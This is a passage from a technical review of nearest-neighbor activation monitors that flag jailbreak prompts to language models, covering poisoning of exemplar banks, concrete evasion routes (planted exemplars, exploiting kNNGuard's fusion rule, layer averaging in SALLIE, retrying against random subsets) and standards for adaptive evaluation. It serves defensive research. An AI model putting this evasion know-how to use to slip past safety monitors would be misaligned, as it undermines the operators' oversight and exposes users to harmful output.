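An operator who updates the bank from live traffic lets outsiders change it as well as learn about it. Suppose the operator stores flagged prompts as unsafe exemplars and prompts that users report as false alarms as safe ones. An attacker can then try to get their own prompts into the bank. Planted safe exemplars could make the monitor pass similar attacks, and planted unsafe ones could make it block other people's harmless requests.

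Having people check the labels stops the crudest attempts. But a planted prompt may be harmless and still produce an activation close to those of harmful requests. A reviewer would correctly label it safe, and the monitor would then count that label toward passing nearby harmful prompts.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, proved a limit on what planted entries can do to a plain vote. Let v_unsafe and v_safe be the votes on a prompt that the monitor flags by majority, with k odd. The verdict can't change if the attacker adds, removes or alters at most e entries, where

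e = ⌈(v_unsafe − v_safe) / 2⌉ − 1

and the brackets mean rounding up. The reason is that each altered entry changes at most one of the k votes. The unsafe side loses at most one vote and the safe side gains at most one, so the margin shrinks by at most two.

If 13 neighbors vote 10 to 3 for unsafe, the margin is 7, half of that rounds up to 4, and e is 3. Three planted entries can at worst make the vote 7 to 6, which is still unsafe, but a fourth could make it 6 to 7. A single planted entry could reverse a vote that started at 7 to 6.

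An operator can calculate a more exact limit if attackers can only add entries. Each new neighbor pushes out the farthest of the 13, which doesn't reduce the number of unsafe neighbors if the one pushed out was safe. After e additions, the prompt will stay flagged if at least seven of its nearest 13 − e original neighbors are unsafe. In the 10-to-3 example, the prompt will stay flagged after six additions if the three safe neighbors are the farthest ones, but after only three if they are the nearest.

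Attackers may also reword the prompt after planting entries. The certified radius for movement in activation space extends to this case. With m = (k + 1)/2, and with u_m and s_m again standing for the distances to the m-th nearest unsafe and safe exemplars, the radius after e additions is

r = (s_(m−e) − u_m) / 2

for any e smaller than m. With 13 neighbors and no planted entries, the formula uses the seventh nearest safe exemplar. With three planted entries it uses the fourth nearest, which is closer, so the radius shrinks. If the result is negative, the formula guarantees nothing.

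The number of neighbors, k, limits how many planted entries a vote is guaranteed to survive. With k = 13, even a unanimous vote is guaranteed to survive only six, however large the bank is. Jia and colleagues used 5,000 neighbors in their main experiments on images and considered attackers who could alter up to 1,000 entries. They found that a smaller k was more accurate without an attack, but its guaranteed accuracy fell faster as more entries were altered. On CIFAR-10 with 500 altered entries, guaranteed accuracy improved by 43% when they compared images by the features of a large pretrained network, which they assumed nobody had tampered with.

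They also derived a stronger guarantee for groups of inputs, which relies on the attacker having to divide a limited number of planted entries among them. It applies only when the inputs have different predicted labels and the rule counts all neighbors within a fixed distance. It would therefore do little for a safety monitor, where the attacker wants many unsafe prompts to pass and one group of planted entries might work for all of them.

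Most current monitors use more complicated rules than a single vote, which can make planting easier. In SALLIE, one planted exemplar can take a vote at every layer. For text on Phi-3.5, SALLIE flags a prompt when at least 52 of the 80 votes are unsafe. If all 80 are unsafe, one planted safe exemplar that is close to the prompt at all 16 layers reduces the count to 64, and a second reduces it to 48, so the prompt passes. For images on the same model, six unsafe votes are enough for a flag, so a single planted unsafe exemplar could supply eight and block a harmless image whose neighbors were all safe.

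kNNGuard's weights remove the bound altogether. Suppose 12 unsafe neighbors are at distance 0.7 and one planted safe exemplar is at 0.01. The unsafe weights add up to 17 and the safe weight is 100, so the activation score at that layer is 0.15. To get that close, the planted prompt would probably have to be nearly identical to the attack, and a reviewer should notice that. Limiting the weight of any one neighbor would restore some protection. Planted entries also alter the mean and spread that kNNGuard uses to standardize activations, and in a bank of 100 even a few could shift every distance slightly.

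KCD is harder to influence by planting exemplars if its compression network stays fixed. After an attacker plants e safe exemplars right next to a prompt, the monitor uses the distance to what was originally the (50 − e)-th nearest safe exemplar. A few planted entries would usually change that distance very little. Retraining the network would give planted entries another way to affect the result. kNNGuard needs no retraining, but Abdelfattah and colleagues can update it quickly only because a few entries can decide the verdict.

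## Which changes make evasion harder, and what do they cost?

An operator can make a nearest-neighbor monitor harder to evade by applying stricter criteria for passing a prompt, keeping part of the monitor secret, or monitoring more than the prompt. Many of these changes take almost no extra computation, but most increase false alarms, and researchers have tested only a few against attackers who knew about them.

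### Agreement across layers

SALLIE averages the share of unsafe neighbors over its layers, so low shares at some layers can offset high shares at others. Its text settings for Phi-3.5 use five neighbors at each of 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65. If all five neighbors are unsafe at four layers and two of five are unsafe at the other 12, the average is 0.55 and the prompt passes. A stricter monitor that required every layer's share to be below the threshold would flag this prompt.

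The stricter rule increases false alarms. If each layer alone flags 1% of harmless prompts, the 16 layers together flag between 1% (if they all flag the same prompts) and 16% (if no two layers flag the same prompt). The operator then has to raise the thresholds, which undoes part of the added protection against evasion.

More layers also add less information than their number suggests. Each layer only adds an update to the previous layer's activation, so nearby layers largely repeat each other. If n equally noisy scores each have correlation ρ with the others, their average is as reliable as the average of this many independent scores:

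n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.8, nine layers are worth about 1.2 independent ones, hardly more than three layers are.

*Revisiting JBShield* measured how extra layers affect RTV (Representation Trajectory Verification), a monitor it proposes. The test used 164 attack prompts designed against a different monitor, with thresholds set for a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Layers that RTV reads | Attack prompts caught |
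|---|---|
| 18 | 98% |
| 25 | 69% |
| 32 | 95% |
| 18 and 32 | 99% |
| 18, 25 and 32 | 100% |
| Five layers from 18 to 32 | 100% |

One well-chosen layer did almost as well as five. Reading the last five tokens instead of just the last, at the same three layers, raised detection from 93% to 100%. Detection was already so high that these figures can't show how much extra layers would help against an attack designed for RTV.

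Correlation between layers can help a monitor that has learned the normal correlation. Suppose two layers' scores each have a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. A prompt that scores 1 above average at both layers is at a Mahalanobis distance of only 1.0 from the average, because the two scores often rise together, while a prompt that scores 1 above average at one layer and 1 below at the other is at a distance of 4.5. A prompt disguised at one layer but not the next would stand out. MTK's check for unusual sequences across layers may benefit from the same effect.

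### Combining two scores

kNNGuard lets the more confident of its two scores decide, so a low text score can override activations that point to an unsafe prompt. Averaging the scores doesn't always fix this. With an activation score of 0.70 and a text score of 0.05, the plain average is 0.375, and the prompt still passes. If either score could raise a flag by itself, the monitor would catch this prompt at a threshold of 0.5, and an attacker would have to lower both scores at once.

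If each score alone flags 3% of harmless prompts, a rule that flags a prompt when either score does will flag between 3% and 6% of them. If the two scores rarely flag the same harmless prompts, the operator has to limit each score to flagging about 0.5% to keep the total at 1%, and each will then miss more attacks.

Whether to let the text score raise flags depends on the task. On harmful content in prompts of over 1,000 tokens, Ronchetti measured an AUROC of 0.81 and 0.76 for the text score on the two models' test sets, far above the activation score, so an operator would want to use it there. On checking answers against source passages, adding the text score to the activation score lowered the AUROC on medium-length inputs from 0.853 to 0.837, even with a bank of suitable length. The text score is nearly random on this task, so letting it raise flags would add false alarms and catch almost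 nothing extra.

Some monitors use the opposite rule and flag a prompt only if two signals both indicate danger. JBShield, an earlier monitor of activations, requires both a "toxic" score and a "jailbreak" score to exceed their thresholds. This reduces false alarms, but an attacker needs to lower only one score. JBShield's designers had reported that no adaptive attack succeeded against it on Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. In *Revisiting JBShield*, 41% to 53% of the attack prompts worked and went unflagged across five setups, even though the jailbreak score was above its threshold for every one of them.

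### Prompts unlike anything in the bank

A monitor could override the vote and withhold the "safe" label when a prompt is too far from every safe exemplar. This should catch many static jailbreaks, since they tend to lie in separate regions of activation space.

It would also catch harmless prompts on unfamiliar subjects, which is why JailDAM lost so much precision when Hua and colleagues added such inputs. JailDAM learns to compress and reconstruct only familiar harmless inputs, and it treats a large reconstruction error as a sign of attack. The average error was 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for attacks and 0.166 for harmless questions about medical images, so the medical questions looked slightly more suspicious than the attacks. The AUROC, which unlike precision doesn't depend on the proportion of harmless inputs in the test, also fell, from 0.91 to 0.71. JailDAM still caught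 95% of attacks, so nearly all of the decline came from false alarms.

Hua's team then added a second model to JailDAM, trained on attacks, and compared the two models' reconstruction errors. On a harder benchmark, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.92 and the detection rate from 71% to 93%, but the false alarm rate fell only from 27% to 24%. Comparing the two classes also loses the protection a distance limit was meant to provide against prompts far from both classes.

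Long prompts would be a particular problem for a distance limit in kNNGuard because they tend to be further from its exemplars than short ones. A limit of 0.8, which falls between the average distances Ronchetti measured for short and long inputs, would hold back a large share of long prompts regardless of content.

An operator can reduce the harm by sending distant prompts to a slower check instead of blocking them. If 10% of prompts go to a second model that costs as much to run as the first, the total cost rises by 10%, compared with 100% for checking every prompt. This looks like a good use of distance for unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't solve adaptive attacks. Bailey and colleagues evaded monitors that flag activations far from harmless ones, and a prompt whose activations end up close to safe exemplars would never reach the slower check.

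### RTV: fifteen measurements instead of a vote

RTV combines a distance limit with agreement across layers. It first computes a refusal direction at each layer by subtracting the average activation of harmless prompts from that of harmful ones. Earlier research found that moving a model's activations along this direction makes the model refuse, and that removing the direction stops refusals. For each new prompt, RTV measures the cosine similarity between the activation and the layer's refusal direction at the last five token positions in each of three layers. The resulting 15 numbers form the prompt's fingerprint, f.

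RTV then computes the Mahalanobis distance from f to the fingerprints of harmless prompts and to those of ordinary harmful ones. The score is the smaller of the two:

M = min(d_harmless, d_harmful)

RTV flags prompts with high scores because they resemble neither class. An ordinary harmful request gets a low score and passes, because RTV relies on the model's own training to refuse it. This is sensible if the model does refuse such requests, but a mildly worded one could get past both RTV and the refusal training.

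*Revisiting JBShield* tested RTV on Llama-3-8B against attackers who knew its fingerprint, statistics and threshold. The stronger of two attacks, each run on 100 prompts, got the model to comply without being flagged on 7% of them. The search took about 13 times as many steps as the one against JBShield. About 95% of the attack prompts got the model to comply, so RTV, not refusal training, stopped nearly all of them. The paper attributes RTV's resistance to a conflict between the attacker's two goals, because suppressing the refusal also moves the fingerprint away from that of harmless prompts.

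The 7% result is good, but it is probably not the worst case. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 14%. The same researchers designed the monitor and the attack, and most searches ended at a fixed step limit, so a longer search might succeed more often. They also adapted only one style of attack. RTV caught just 58% of 50 static prompts from another method, which rewrites requests in fluent language. The study doesn't report how many of those prompts worked, but an attacker has an obvious reason to start from them.

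The 7% figure was also measured at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. When the threshold was set for 1%, RTV caught 81% of the attack prompts designed against JBShield, down from 100%. The study didn't repeat the adaptive test at this stricter setting.

RTV needs little data to set up and no examples of jailbreaks. Twenty prompts per class were enough to catch at least 97% of the JBShield attacks, though detection fell to 79% with ten per class. Redrawing the calibration prompts five times hardly changed its AUROC on those attacks, whereas redrawing MTK's bank could change how many attacks it detected in one family from none to all. An operator would have to choose RTV's layers again for another model, and nobody has yet shown that the fingerprint works as well on other models.

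### Pruned banks and retrained features

Pruning exemplars that lie close to others with the opposite label made attacks harder in tests on images and small tables of measurements, but those tests did not involve language models. Pruning may work less well on prompts, because a shopkeeper's question about shoplifting methods and a thief's question about the same methods may produce similar activations. Pruning would then delete at least one of the two, even though these borderline pairs are the examples that most help a monitor distinguish such questions.

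Adversarial training changes the features the monitor uses to find neighbors. The evidence that it helps neighbor-based defenses, from DAEkNN and ASK-Defense, also comes from images. Most of the gain came from retraining the network, and accuracy on genuine images fell.

Doing the same with a language model would take a lot of computation, because the trainer has to find new attacks as the model changes. The stronger attack on RTV took an average of 514 search steps per prompt, so 1,000 such attacks would take about half a million steps, and each step tries many candidates. A builder could reduce the computation by retraining only a small network on top of the activations, such as the one in KCD, but that network can't restore a distinction that the language model's activations don't contain.

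### Random subsets and secret keys

A monitor could also compare each prompt with a random subset of the exemplars in its bank, so that an attacker can't predict which ones it will use. Suppose a one-neighbor monitor includes each exemplar with probability one half. If a harmful prompt passes only because a single safe exemplar is next to it, the monitor will flag the prompt half the time. If the five nearest exemplars are all safe and the sixth is unsafe, the monitor flags the prompt only when all five are missing, which happens about 3% of the time. Random subsets therefore help most against attacks that depend on a few exemplars, including planted ones, and do little against a prompt whose activations have moved into a region where most exemplars are safe.

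Randomness also gives attackers a reason to retry. A prompt that passes one draw in five has an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten independent attempts. The operator can stop exact repeats from working by always using the same draw for the same prompt, but a small change in wording would produce a new draw.

The alternative is to draw one subset and keep it secret. No one has tested this against adaptive attacks on a nearest-neighbor monitor for language models, but a related experiment is discouraging. In *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking*, Aremu, Ognev and colleagues (2026) tested a trained probe against an attacker who didn't have it. The attacker trained a stand-in probe and practiced on it. Among the harmful answers, the share that evaded the real probe rose from 75% with an unadapted attack to 93%. The two probes had evidently learned much the same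 thing from the model, and two samples of typical exemplars would probably produce similar votes for the same reason.

*Revisiting JBShield* also rebuilt JBShield with five different numbers of stored prompts and adapted the attack to each version. The joint evasion rate stayed between 44% and 64%, so rebuilding a monitor needn't remove its weakness. This doesn't test secrecy, because the attacker knew each new version.

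Activation watermarking, the method that Aremu's team proposes, adds a secret that an attacker can't learn from similar data. The operator picks a random direction w at each of several layers, using a secret key. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to move its activations toward w while it writes a harmful answer and away from w while it writes a harmless one. For each token t of the answer, the monitor adds up the cosine similarities over the chosen layers:

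c_t = Σ cos(h_t, w)

The monitor averages c_t over the answer, giving later tokens more weight, and raises an alarm if the result exceeds a threshold. In a space of 2,560 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, so an attacker who learns to avoid one key should learn little about avoiding another.

Aremu's team compared the watermark with the trained probe and two guard models that read the answer's text. All thresholds allowed 1% false alarms. The table shows the share of harmful answers each monitor missed when attackers used the same published jailbreak method with and without adaptation. The adaptive attackers practiced on a stand-in for each monitor.

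| Monitor | Missed, static attack | Missed, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard | 90% | 85% |
| Qwen3Guard | 88% | 79% |
| Trained probe | 75% | 93% |
| Activation watermark | 68% | 37% |

The watermark's 37% adaptive evasion rate is less than half that of any other monitor, and the team presents it as the main result. But adapting to the wrong key made the attack on the watermark considerably less effective, and an attacker could instead use the static version, which evades the watermark 68% of the time. If each monitor faces the more effective of the two attacks, the watermark still does best, but its lead over the next-best monitor falls from 42 percentage points to 20. These rates cover only harmful answers, so they can't be used to tell which attack would produce more usable answers overall.

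Keeping the key secret does seem to work. Aremu and colleagues also tried practicing against four keys at once, and only 16 of 1,000 candidates evaded all four. Six of those 16 evaded a fifth key, about the same rate as with one practice key, although 16 is a very small sample. The team thinks the remaining evasion comes from answers that produce a weak watermark under any key.

The drawbacks are greater than for a bank of exemplars. The operator must fine-tune the model on answers labeled to show where the harmful content begins. Across seven standard benchmarks, score changes ranged from a gain of 0.1 points to a loss of 2.2 points, the latter in coding. The operator also has to keep the monitor's verdicts hidden, because the tests assume that an attacker can't query it. Blocking flagged answers reveals those verdicts, so the published results apply to monitoring that silently flags answers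 for staff to review later.

A secret key is harder to add to an ordinary nearest-neighbor monitor. For example, a secret rotation of all activations leaves every distance unchanged, so an attacker could ignore it and practice on the original activations.

### Watching many prompts and limiting attempts

Searching for an evasive prompt through a hosted service can take many attempts, which may look unusual together even if each one passes the monitor. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* tests whether the activations from a batch of incoming prompts could have come from the same distribution as those from attack-free reference traffic. On one collection of jailbreaks, it detected attacks significantly better than standard two-sample tests.

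The paper also reports that jailbreaks fall into two groups whose activations differ from harmless ones in almost perpendicular directions, and presents this as evidence that no single direction governs refusal. If so, RTV may miss relevant information, because all its measurements at a layer use one refusal direction.

A common measure for comparing two batches is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

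MMD² = (average similarity within the batch) + (average similarity within the reference) − 2 × (average similarity between them)

The measure's expected value is about zero when both samples come from the same source. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) applies it to text embeddings to catch customers who try to copy a model by sending it many queries. The paper sets the threshold using only harmless traffic, and its detector flags whole batches without identifying the suspicious queries.

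Harmless traffic dilutes the signal. If a share p of the batch consists of attacks, MMD² is p² times what it would be for a batch of attacks alone. Random variation shrinks in inverse proportion to the batch size, so the batch has to grow in proportion to 1/p². If the share of attacks falls from 10% to 1%, the operator needs a batch 100 times as large. Testing each account separately avoids much of this dilution, unless the attacker spreads attempts over many accounts.

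Batch tests can also repeat JailDAM's mistake on a larger scale, because a hospital's prompts may differ from the reference traffic as clearly as an attacker's do. The operator therefore needs a suitable reference for each kind of customer. Batch tests also do nothing against an attacker who has a working copy of the monitor, searches offline and sends only the finished prompt.

Query limits are simpler but have the same blind spot. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of producing harmful output unflagged, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and about a 10% chance in ten. Limiting all prompts this tightly would make most services useless. An operator can limit flagged prompts instead, for example by reviewing any account with five flags among its last 100 prompts.

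With a 1% false alarm rate, an honest user would have five or more false alarms in about 0.3% of such stretches. An attacker who is flagged on half of their attempts would reach the limit after about ten attempts. The estimate for honest users assumes false alarms are spread evenly, but they probably aren't. A nurse who often asks about overdoses could trigger far more than average, so reaching the limit should lead to a review rather than an automatic ban.

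### Checking the answer

An attack succeeds only if the answer contains something harmful, even when the prompt's activation looks harmless. Checking the answer can therefore catch attacks that evaded the prompt monitor, including those an attacker prepared offline.

Liu, Liu and colleagues found in *TrajGuard* (2026) that activations during the answer carry stronger and more stable signs of risk than those from the prompt. As the model responded to a jailbreak, its activations gradually moved closer to a region associated with harmful requests. Their monitor computes the means and covariances of activations for harmless and harmful instructions. As the model writes, the monitor compares its activations' Mahalanobis distances to the two classes and combines the results over a sliding window of tokens. Like kNNGuard, it requires no training.

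Checking during the answer matters because many services display text as the model produces it. *NExT-Guard* points out that a check that waits for the complete answer comes too late to keep the user from reading harmful text. It proposes reading the internal signals of an existing safety classifier token by token, which avoids the expense of labeling individual tokens for training.

Because false alarms accumulate over repeated checks, the operator has to set the threshold for whole answers rather than single windows. Delaying the display by one window gives the monitor time to act but slows the response.

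Answer checks also miss many harmful answers. At a 1% false alarm rate, LlamaGuard and Qwen3Guard, which both read the model's answers, missed between 39% and 90% of harmful ones across the four static jailbreak methods that Aremu and colleagues tried. An attacker who knows about the check can look for answers that remain useful but don't trigger it. Adding an answer check to a prompt monitor means the attacker has to evade both, but multiplying their miss rates would overstate the protection if the same prompts tend to get past both.

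## What must an adaptive evaluation include?

A claim that a monitor withstood adaptive attacks is only as strong as the attacks used to test it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 published defenses for language models, most of whose designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The paper's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. They were known techniques, adapted to each defense and run with a lot of computation.

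Four of the 12 defenses were filters that classify text, the closest in purpose to a nearest-neighbor monitor. An automated search with access to the filter's confidence score evaded three of them more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Another defense, a model trained to resist injected instructions, had let 2% of a standard set of attacks succeed, compared with 96% of adaptive attacks.

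None of the 12 compared activations with stored exemplars, so these results don't predict how often such a monitor would fail. They do show that a near-zero success rate for static attacks is weak evidence of robustness. Even a strong test can't prove a monitor robust. It can only show that the testers failed to break it, so anyone judging the result has to decide whether they really tried.

### State the attacker's access and budget

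Testers should state whether the attacker had the model, the monitor's code, the exemplar bank, the threshold, or only the verdicts. One of the 12 defenses relies on a hidden test prompt that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Attacks that didn't use knowledge of the defense succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks with full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time. Reporting only the first figure would make the defense look better than it is.

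The attacker's budget includes computation, queries to the real monitor, and attempts at each request. Nasr and colleagues argue for a generous computing budget, because computational difficulty offers no serious protection if a GPU cluster can break the defense in a day. One widely used search method runs the model about 256,000 times to optimize a single short piece of text, so a test that stops after a few thousand runs may be far too short.

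The number of attempts can change the result just as much. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, on injected instructions in coding tasks. Attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be 38% and 99%. Testers therefore need to measure success at several numbers of attempts, since they can't reliably calculate it from the single-attempt rate.

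### Fix the threshold first, on realistic traffic

A threshold chosen after the attacks can make almost any monitor look good, because a small increase in the false alarm rate can greatly raise detection, as it did for MTK on one attack family. The operator should therefore choose the acceptable false alarm rate before the attacks, set the threshold on harmless prompts like those the service receives, and keep it fixed. The test report should include the actual false alarm rate, measured on a separate set of harmless prompts.

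The target false-alarm rate should also be one the operator could tolerate. Tehabsim and colleagues set detection thresholds on real users' prompts. They found that MTK caught an average of 55% to 74% of static attacks, depending on the model, at a 5% false-alarm rate, but only 13% to 37% at 1%. None of the other detectors they tested that use a model's internal signals averaged more than 42% at 1%. An adaptive test at 5% therefore starts from a much stronger monitor than many operators could actually run.

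Measuring a low false-positive rate precisely requires many harmless prompts. If 2 out of 200 exceed the threshold, the measured rate is 1%, but the 95% upper bound on the true rate is 3.1%. If 100 out of 10,000 exceed it, the bound falls to 1.2%.

### Attack the whole system

An attacker only needs one weak route through the deployed system, so testers have to try all of them. In kNNGuard, the fusion rule offers such a route. Suppose the activation score is above 0.5 by an amount a, and the text score is below 0.5 by an amount e. When the two confidences are similar, the rule in Ronchetti's description gives a final score of

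(a(0.5 + a) + e(0.5 − e)) / (a + e) = 0.5 + a − e

At a threshold of 0.5, the prompt passes whenever e is greater than a. When the confidences differ by more than 0.1, only the more confident score is used, which gives the same verdict. The score further from 0.5 therefore always determines the verdict at this threshold. For example, an activation score of 0.90 and a text score of 0.05 combine to 0.45, so the prompt passes.

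A tester who attacked only the activations could get a misleading result. The attack might fail because the text score still triggered the alarm, or the tester might miss prompts that pass on the text score alone. A full test attacks each score separately, then both together through the fusion rule.

Zhang and colleagues' attacks on MTK targeted the distances to safe and unsafe exemplars but not the outlier detector that produces the verdict. On three models, Tehabsim's team counted how many unsafe exemplars were closer to a prompt than its nearest safe exemplar, and found lower counts for one attack family than for harmless prompts. MTK flags unusual sequences, which aren't necessarily closer to unsafe exemplars, so an attack on distances alone may optimize for the wrong thing.

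The test should also include any other defenses an attacker must get past to get a harmful answer, such as the model's refusals and any check on the output. Nasr's team got past several filters used together, so an operator can't assume that a second monitor makes up for a weakness in the first.

### Use several surrogates and search methods

An attack that uses a surrogate, a smooth approximation of the neighbor vote, may fail because of the surrogate, as later attacks on image classifiers showed. Testers should try different kinds of surrogates and check how closely each one matches the real score on the prompts tried during the search.

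An adaptive evaluation should also include methods that need no surrogate. Nasr and colleagues consider gradient methods unreliable for text, since a small change in wording can have a large and unpredictable effect on the model. They generally recommend methods that work on the text directly, including search, reinforcement learning and human effort. The MTK test used three surrogates inside one search method, so they all share that method's weaknesses.

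### Bring in outside testers

Designers know their monitor best and should attack it themselves, but they have little reason to continue once their attacks fail. Most of the designers whose defenses Nasr's team broke had reported near-zero attack success rates. They had often measured these rates with fixed sets of attacks or general-purpose methods not adapted to the defense.

Outside testers should include people as well as programs. Nasr's team held an online competition with more than 500 participants. In a selected set of cases that both people and automated search attempted, the search succeeded in 69% of them and the participants together succeeded in all of them. This doesn't mean that a typical participant could do so, but a popular service also faces many people, and one person who finds a working prompt can share it.

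Outsiders testing a nearest-neighbor monitor need its bank, layer settings and threshold, and a simple way to submit prompts. An operator who can't publish these can give them to a few testers under a confidentiality agreement.

### Report the worst setting

An average over settings describes nobody's attack. In the MTK sweep, it was less than half the joint evasion rate at the worst setting.

Picking the worst result from many small samples tends to overstate the evasion rate, though. Suppose an attack has a true joint evasion rate of 17% at each of 27 settings, and a tester tries 21 prompts at each. The highest of the 27 measured rates would typically be about a third, by chance alone. The tester can correct for this by choosing the worst setting on one set of prompts and measuring it again on a fresh set.

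Testers should also report the share of requests for which at least one setting produced a prompt that worked and wasn't flagged, since an attacker who practices offline needs only one such prompt.

### Repeat the test with redrawn banks

Detection can depend heavily on the choice of exemplars, as it did for MTK. To support a claim about a monitor's design, testers should therefore draw several exemplar banks, reset the threshold for each, and repeat the adaptive attack from the start. Reusing the prompts that beat the first bank instead measures how much an attacker loses by not having the exact bank.

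If a serious weakness appears in 20% of banks, an evaluation that draws five banks has about a one in three chance of missing it. It takes 14 draws to bring that chance below 5%.

An operator who will use only one bank can test just that bank, but the result holds only until the bank is next updated. Adding a few exemplars to kNNGuard takes seconds, while a serious adaptive test may take days. Operators who update often will need a short test for every change and a full one at regular intervals.

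### Compare the monitor with the model's own refusals

The model already refuses some harmful requests and some harmless ones, so its refusals have a detection rate and a false alarm rate, just like a monitor. To compare the two fairly, the tester sets the monitor's threshold so that it flags as many harmless prompts as the model refuses, then counts the harmful prompts that each one catches.

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) ran this comparison on 15 open models. The test set had 1,712 harmful and 536 harmless prompts, most of them reworded so that harmful prompts looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. The typical model refused 4.5% of the harmless prompts. Each figure below is the median across the 15 models, with each model's result measured at its own false alarm rate.

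| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| The model's own refusals | 32% |
| Latent Guard, at the end of the user's request | 23% |
| Latent Guard, just before the answer | 44% |
| Classifier that uses only word frequencies | 24% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model | 40% |

Latent Guard is a prototype monitor because it compares a prompt's activation with the average harmful and harmless activations at every layer. The activation monitors in the study had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on ordinary test prompts resembling their training data. But on reworded prompts, the published version of Latent Guard, which uses the end of the request, caught less than the model's refusals did.

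The two Latent Guard rows differ only in the token they use. Chat systems add fixed markers after the user's text, so "the last token" could mean the last word of the request or the last marker before the answer. At the later position, the score closely tracked whether each model refused. The monitor did better there, with a median gain over refusals of 7 percentage points in Mishra and colleagues' model-by-model comparison. But an attack that gets the model to comply will tend to lower such a score too. Builders of nearest-neighbor monitors should state which token they use and test whether the score mostly predicts refusals.

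The benefit of adding a monitor depends on how it performs on the requests that the model answers. In typical figures for the later position, models refused 32% of harmful prompts and answered the other 68%. Latent Guard flagged 18% of the answered prompts, which adds about 12 percentage points to the 32% already refused. The combined system would turn away between 4.5% and 9% of harmless prompts, depending on how many of them both the model and the monitor reject.

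Even this gain may be overstated. The study counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. Of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, an audit found only 13 that gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial or sanitized, or were refusals in different words. The study tested no nearest-neighbor monitors and no adaptive attacks, so its numbers don't apply to kNNGuard or SALLIE, but its method can be used on them with little effort.

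### Score each prompt on both conditions

An adaptive evaluation must count the prompts that both work and go unflagged. Zhang's team instead multiplied the separate rates, which can give the wrong result. Suppose that 72 of 100 prompts work and the monitor flags 76. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.24 gives a joint evasion rate of 0.17, but the true rate could be anywhere from 0, if all 24 unflagged prompts are among the 28 that didn't work, to 0.24, if all 24 worked.

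In general, if a share A of prompts works and a share U goes unflagged, the joint evasion rate J can lie anywhere in the range

max(0, A + U − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(A, U)

Testers can get the count by recording both outcomes for each prompt, without running extra attacks. They should run the final prompts through the deployed system as ordinary text, because a surrogate's estimate of either outcome may be wrong.

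The evaluation must also determine which answers are harmful, and automated judges make mistakes. Tehabsim's team checked 40 answers that an automated judge had labeled harmful and found that only 3 met a stricter standard of usable harm. Nasr and colleagues warn that attacks can exploit a judge's errors, and they checked their successful attacks by hand. To measure the joint evasion rate, people only need to read the answers to unflagged prompts, which in this example means 24 answers rather than 100.

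### Use enough prompts

Zero successes in a small test leaves a lot of room for failure. If the true joint evasion rate is p, the chance of seeing no evasions in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

which is roughly 3/n.

| Trials with no evasions | 95% upper bound on the joint evasion rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
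| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even a 0.6% success rate per attempt would give an attacker about a 45% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The bound also covers only the attack the testers used, and a better attack could succeed much more often.

The trials need to differ from each other. In MTK's released data, the 500 prompts from one attack family make the same underlying request, so they are closer to one test repeated 500 times than to 500 tests. Tehabsim's team built 850 prompts of the same type, each with a different request. MTK still missed nearly all of them on two models and 89% on a third, so the original finding held up, but nobody could have known that from the first set. A test report should give the number of distinct requests as well as the number of prompts.

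### Check that the attack was competent

A low attack success rate can mean that the monitor is strong or that the attack is broken. A few checks help distinguish these cases, and readers can apply most of the checks to published results.

The attack's success rate should rise or stay level as the budget grows, because an attacker with 1,000 search steps can keep the best prompt from the first 500. If the rate is still rising when the test stops, the final figure understates what a larger budget could achieve. If it stays near zero at every budget, the search may be stuck.

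An adaptive evaluation should include a test in which the search can rewrite the prompt freely, without having to produce harmful output. The attack should nearly always evade the monitor in this test, because almost all harmless prompts pass. If it doesn't, its failure on harder targets is little evidence that the monitor is robust. Version B of the attack on MTK did badly on a test close to this one: MTK caught every prompt even when evasion had 90% of the weight.

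The opposite check is to run the attack without the monitor. The attack should then nearly always get harmful output from the model. Narisetty and colleagues included this control when they tested Progent, a tool that restricts what an AI agent may do. In one of their three applications, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so the zero success rates recorded there with Progent were not evidence that it worked.

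White-box attacks should succeed at least as often as verdict-only attacks, and adaptive attacks at least as often as static ones, because an attacker can always ignore extra information. But when Narisetty's team tested Progent, 4.2% of the static attacks succeeded and only 2.6% of the adaptive ones, averaged over three runs. The team acknowledges that its adaptive attack may have been weak, since disguising the instruction probably also made the agent less likely to follow it. The three runs gave similar results, but repeating the same attack measures only its consistency. When an adaptive attack succeeds less often than a static one, the evaluation should report the higher of the two success rates as its main result.

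Finally, the attack should beat a monitor that the testers have deliberately weakened, such as a version with one neighbor and one layer. Zhang and colleagues' attacks defeated four other detectors, so their basic search evidently worked. But each detector had its own surrogate, so those successes don't show that the surrogates they used on MTK were effective.

### How the four monitors measure up

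Of the four monitors, only MTK has a reported adaptive test. For static attacks, Azov and colleagues handled SALLIE's threshold better than most, since they fixed it on a validation set with more than 15,000 harmless inputs.

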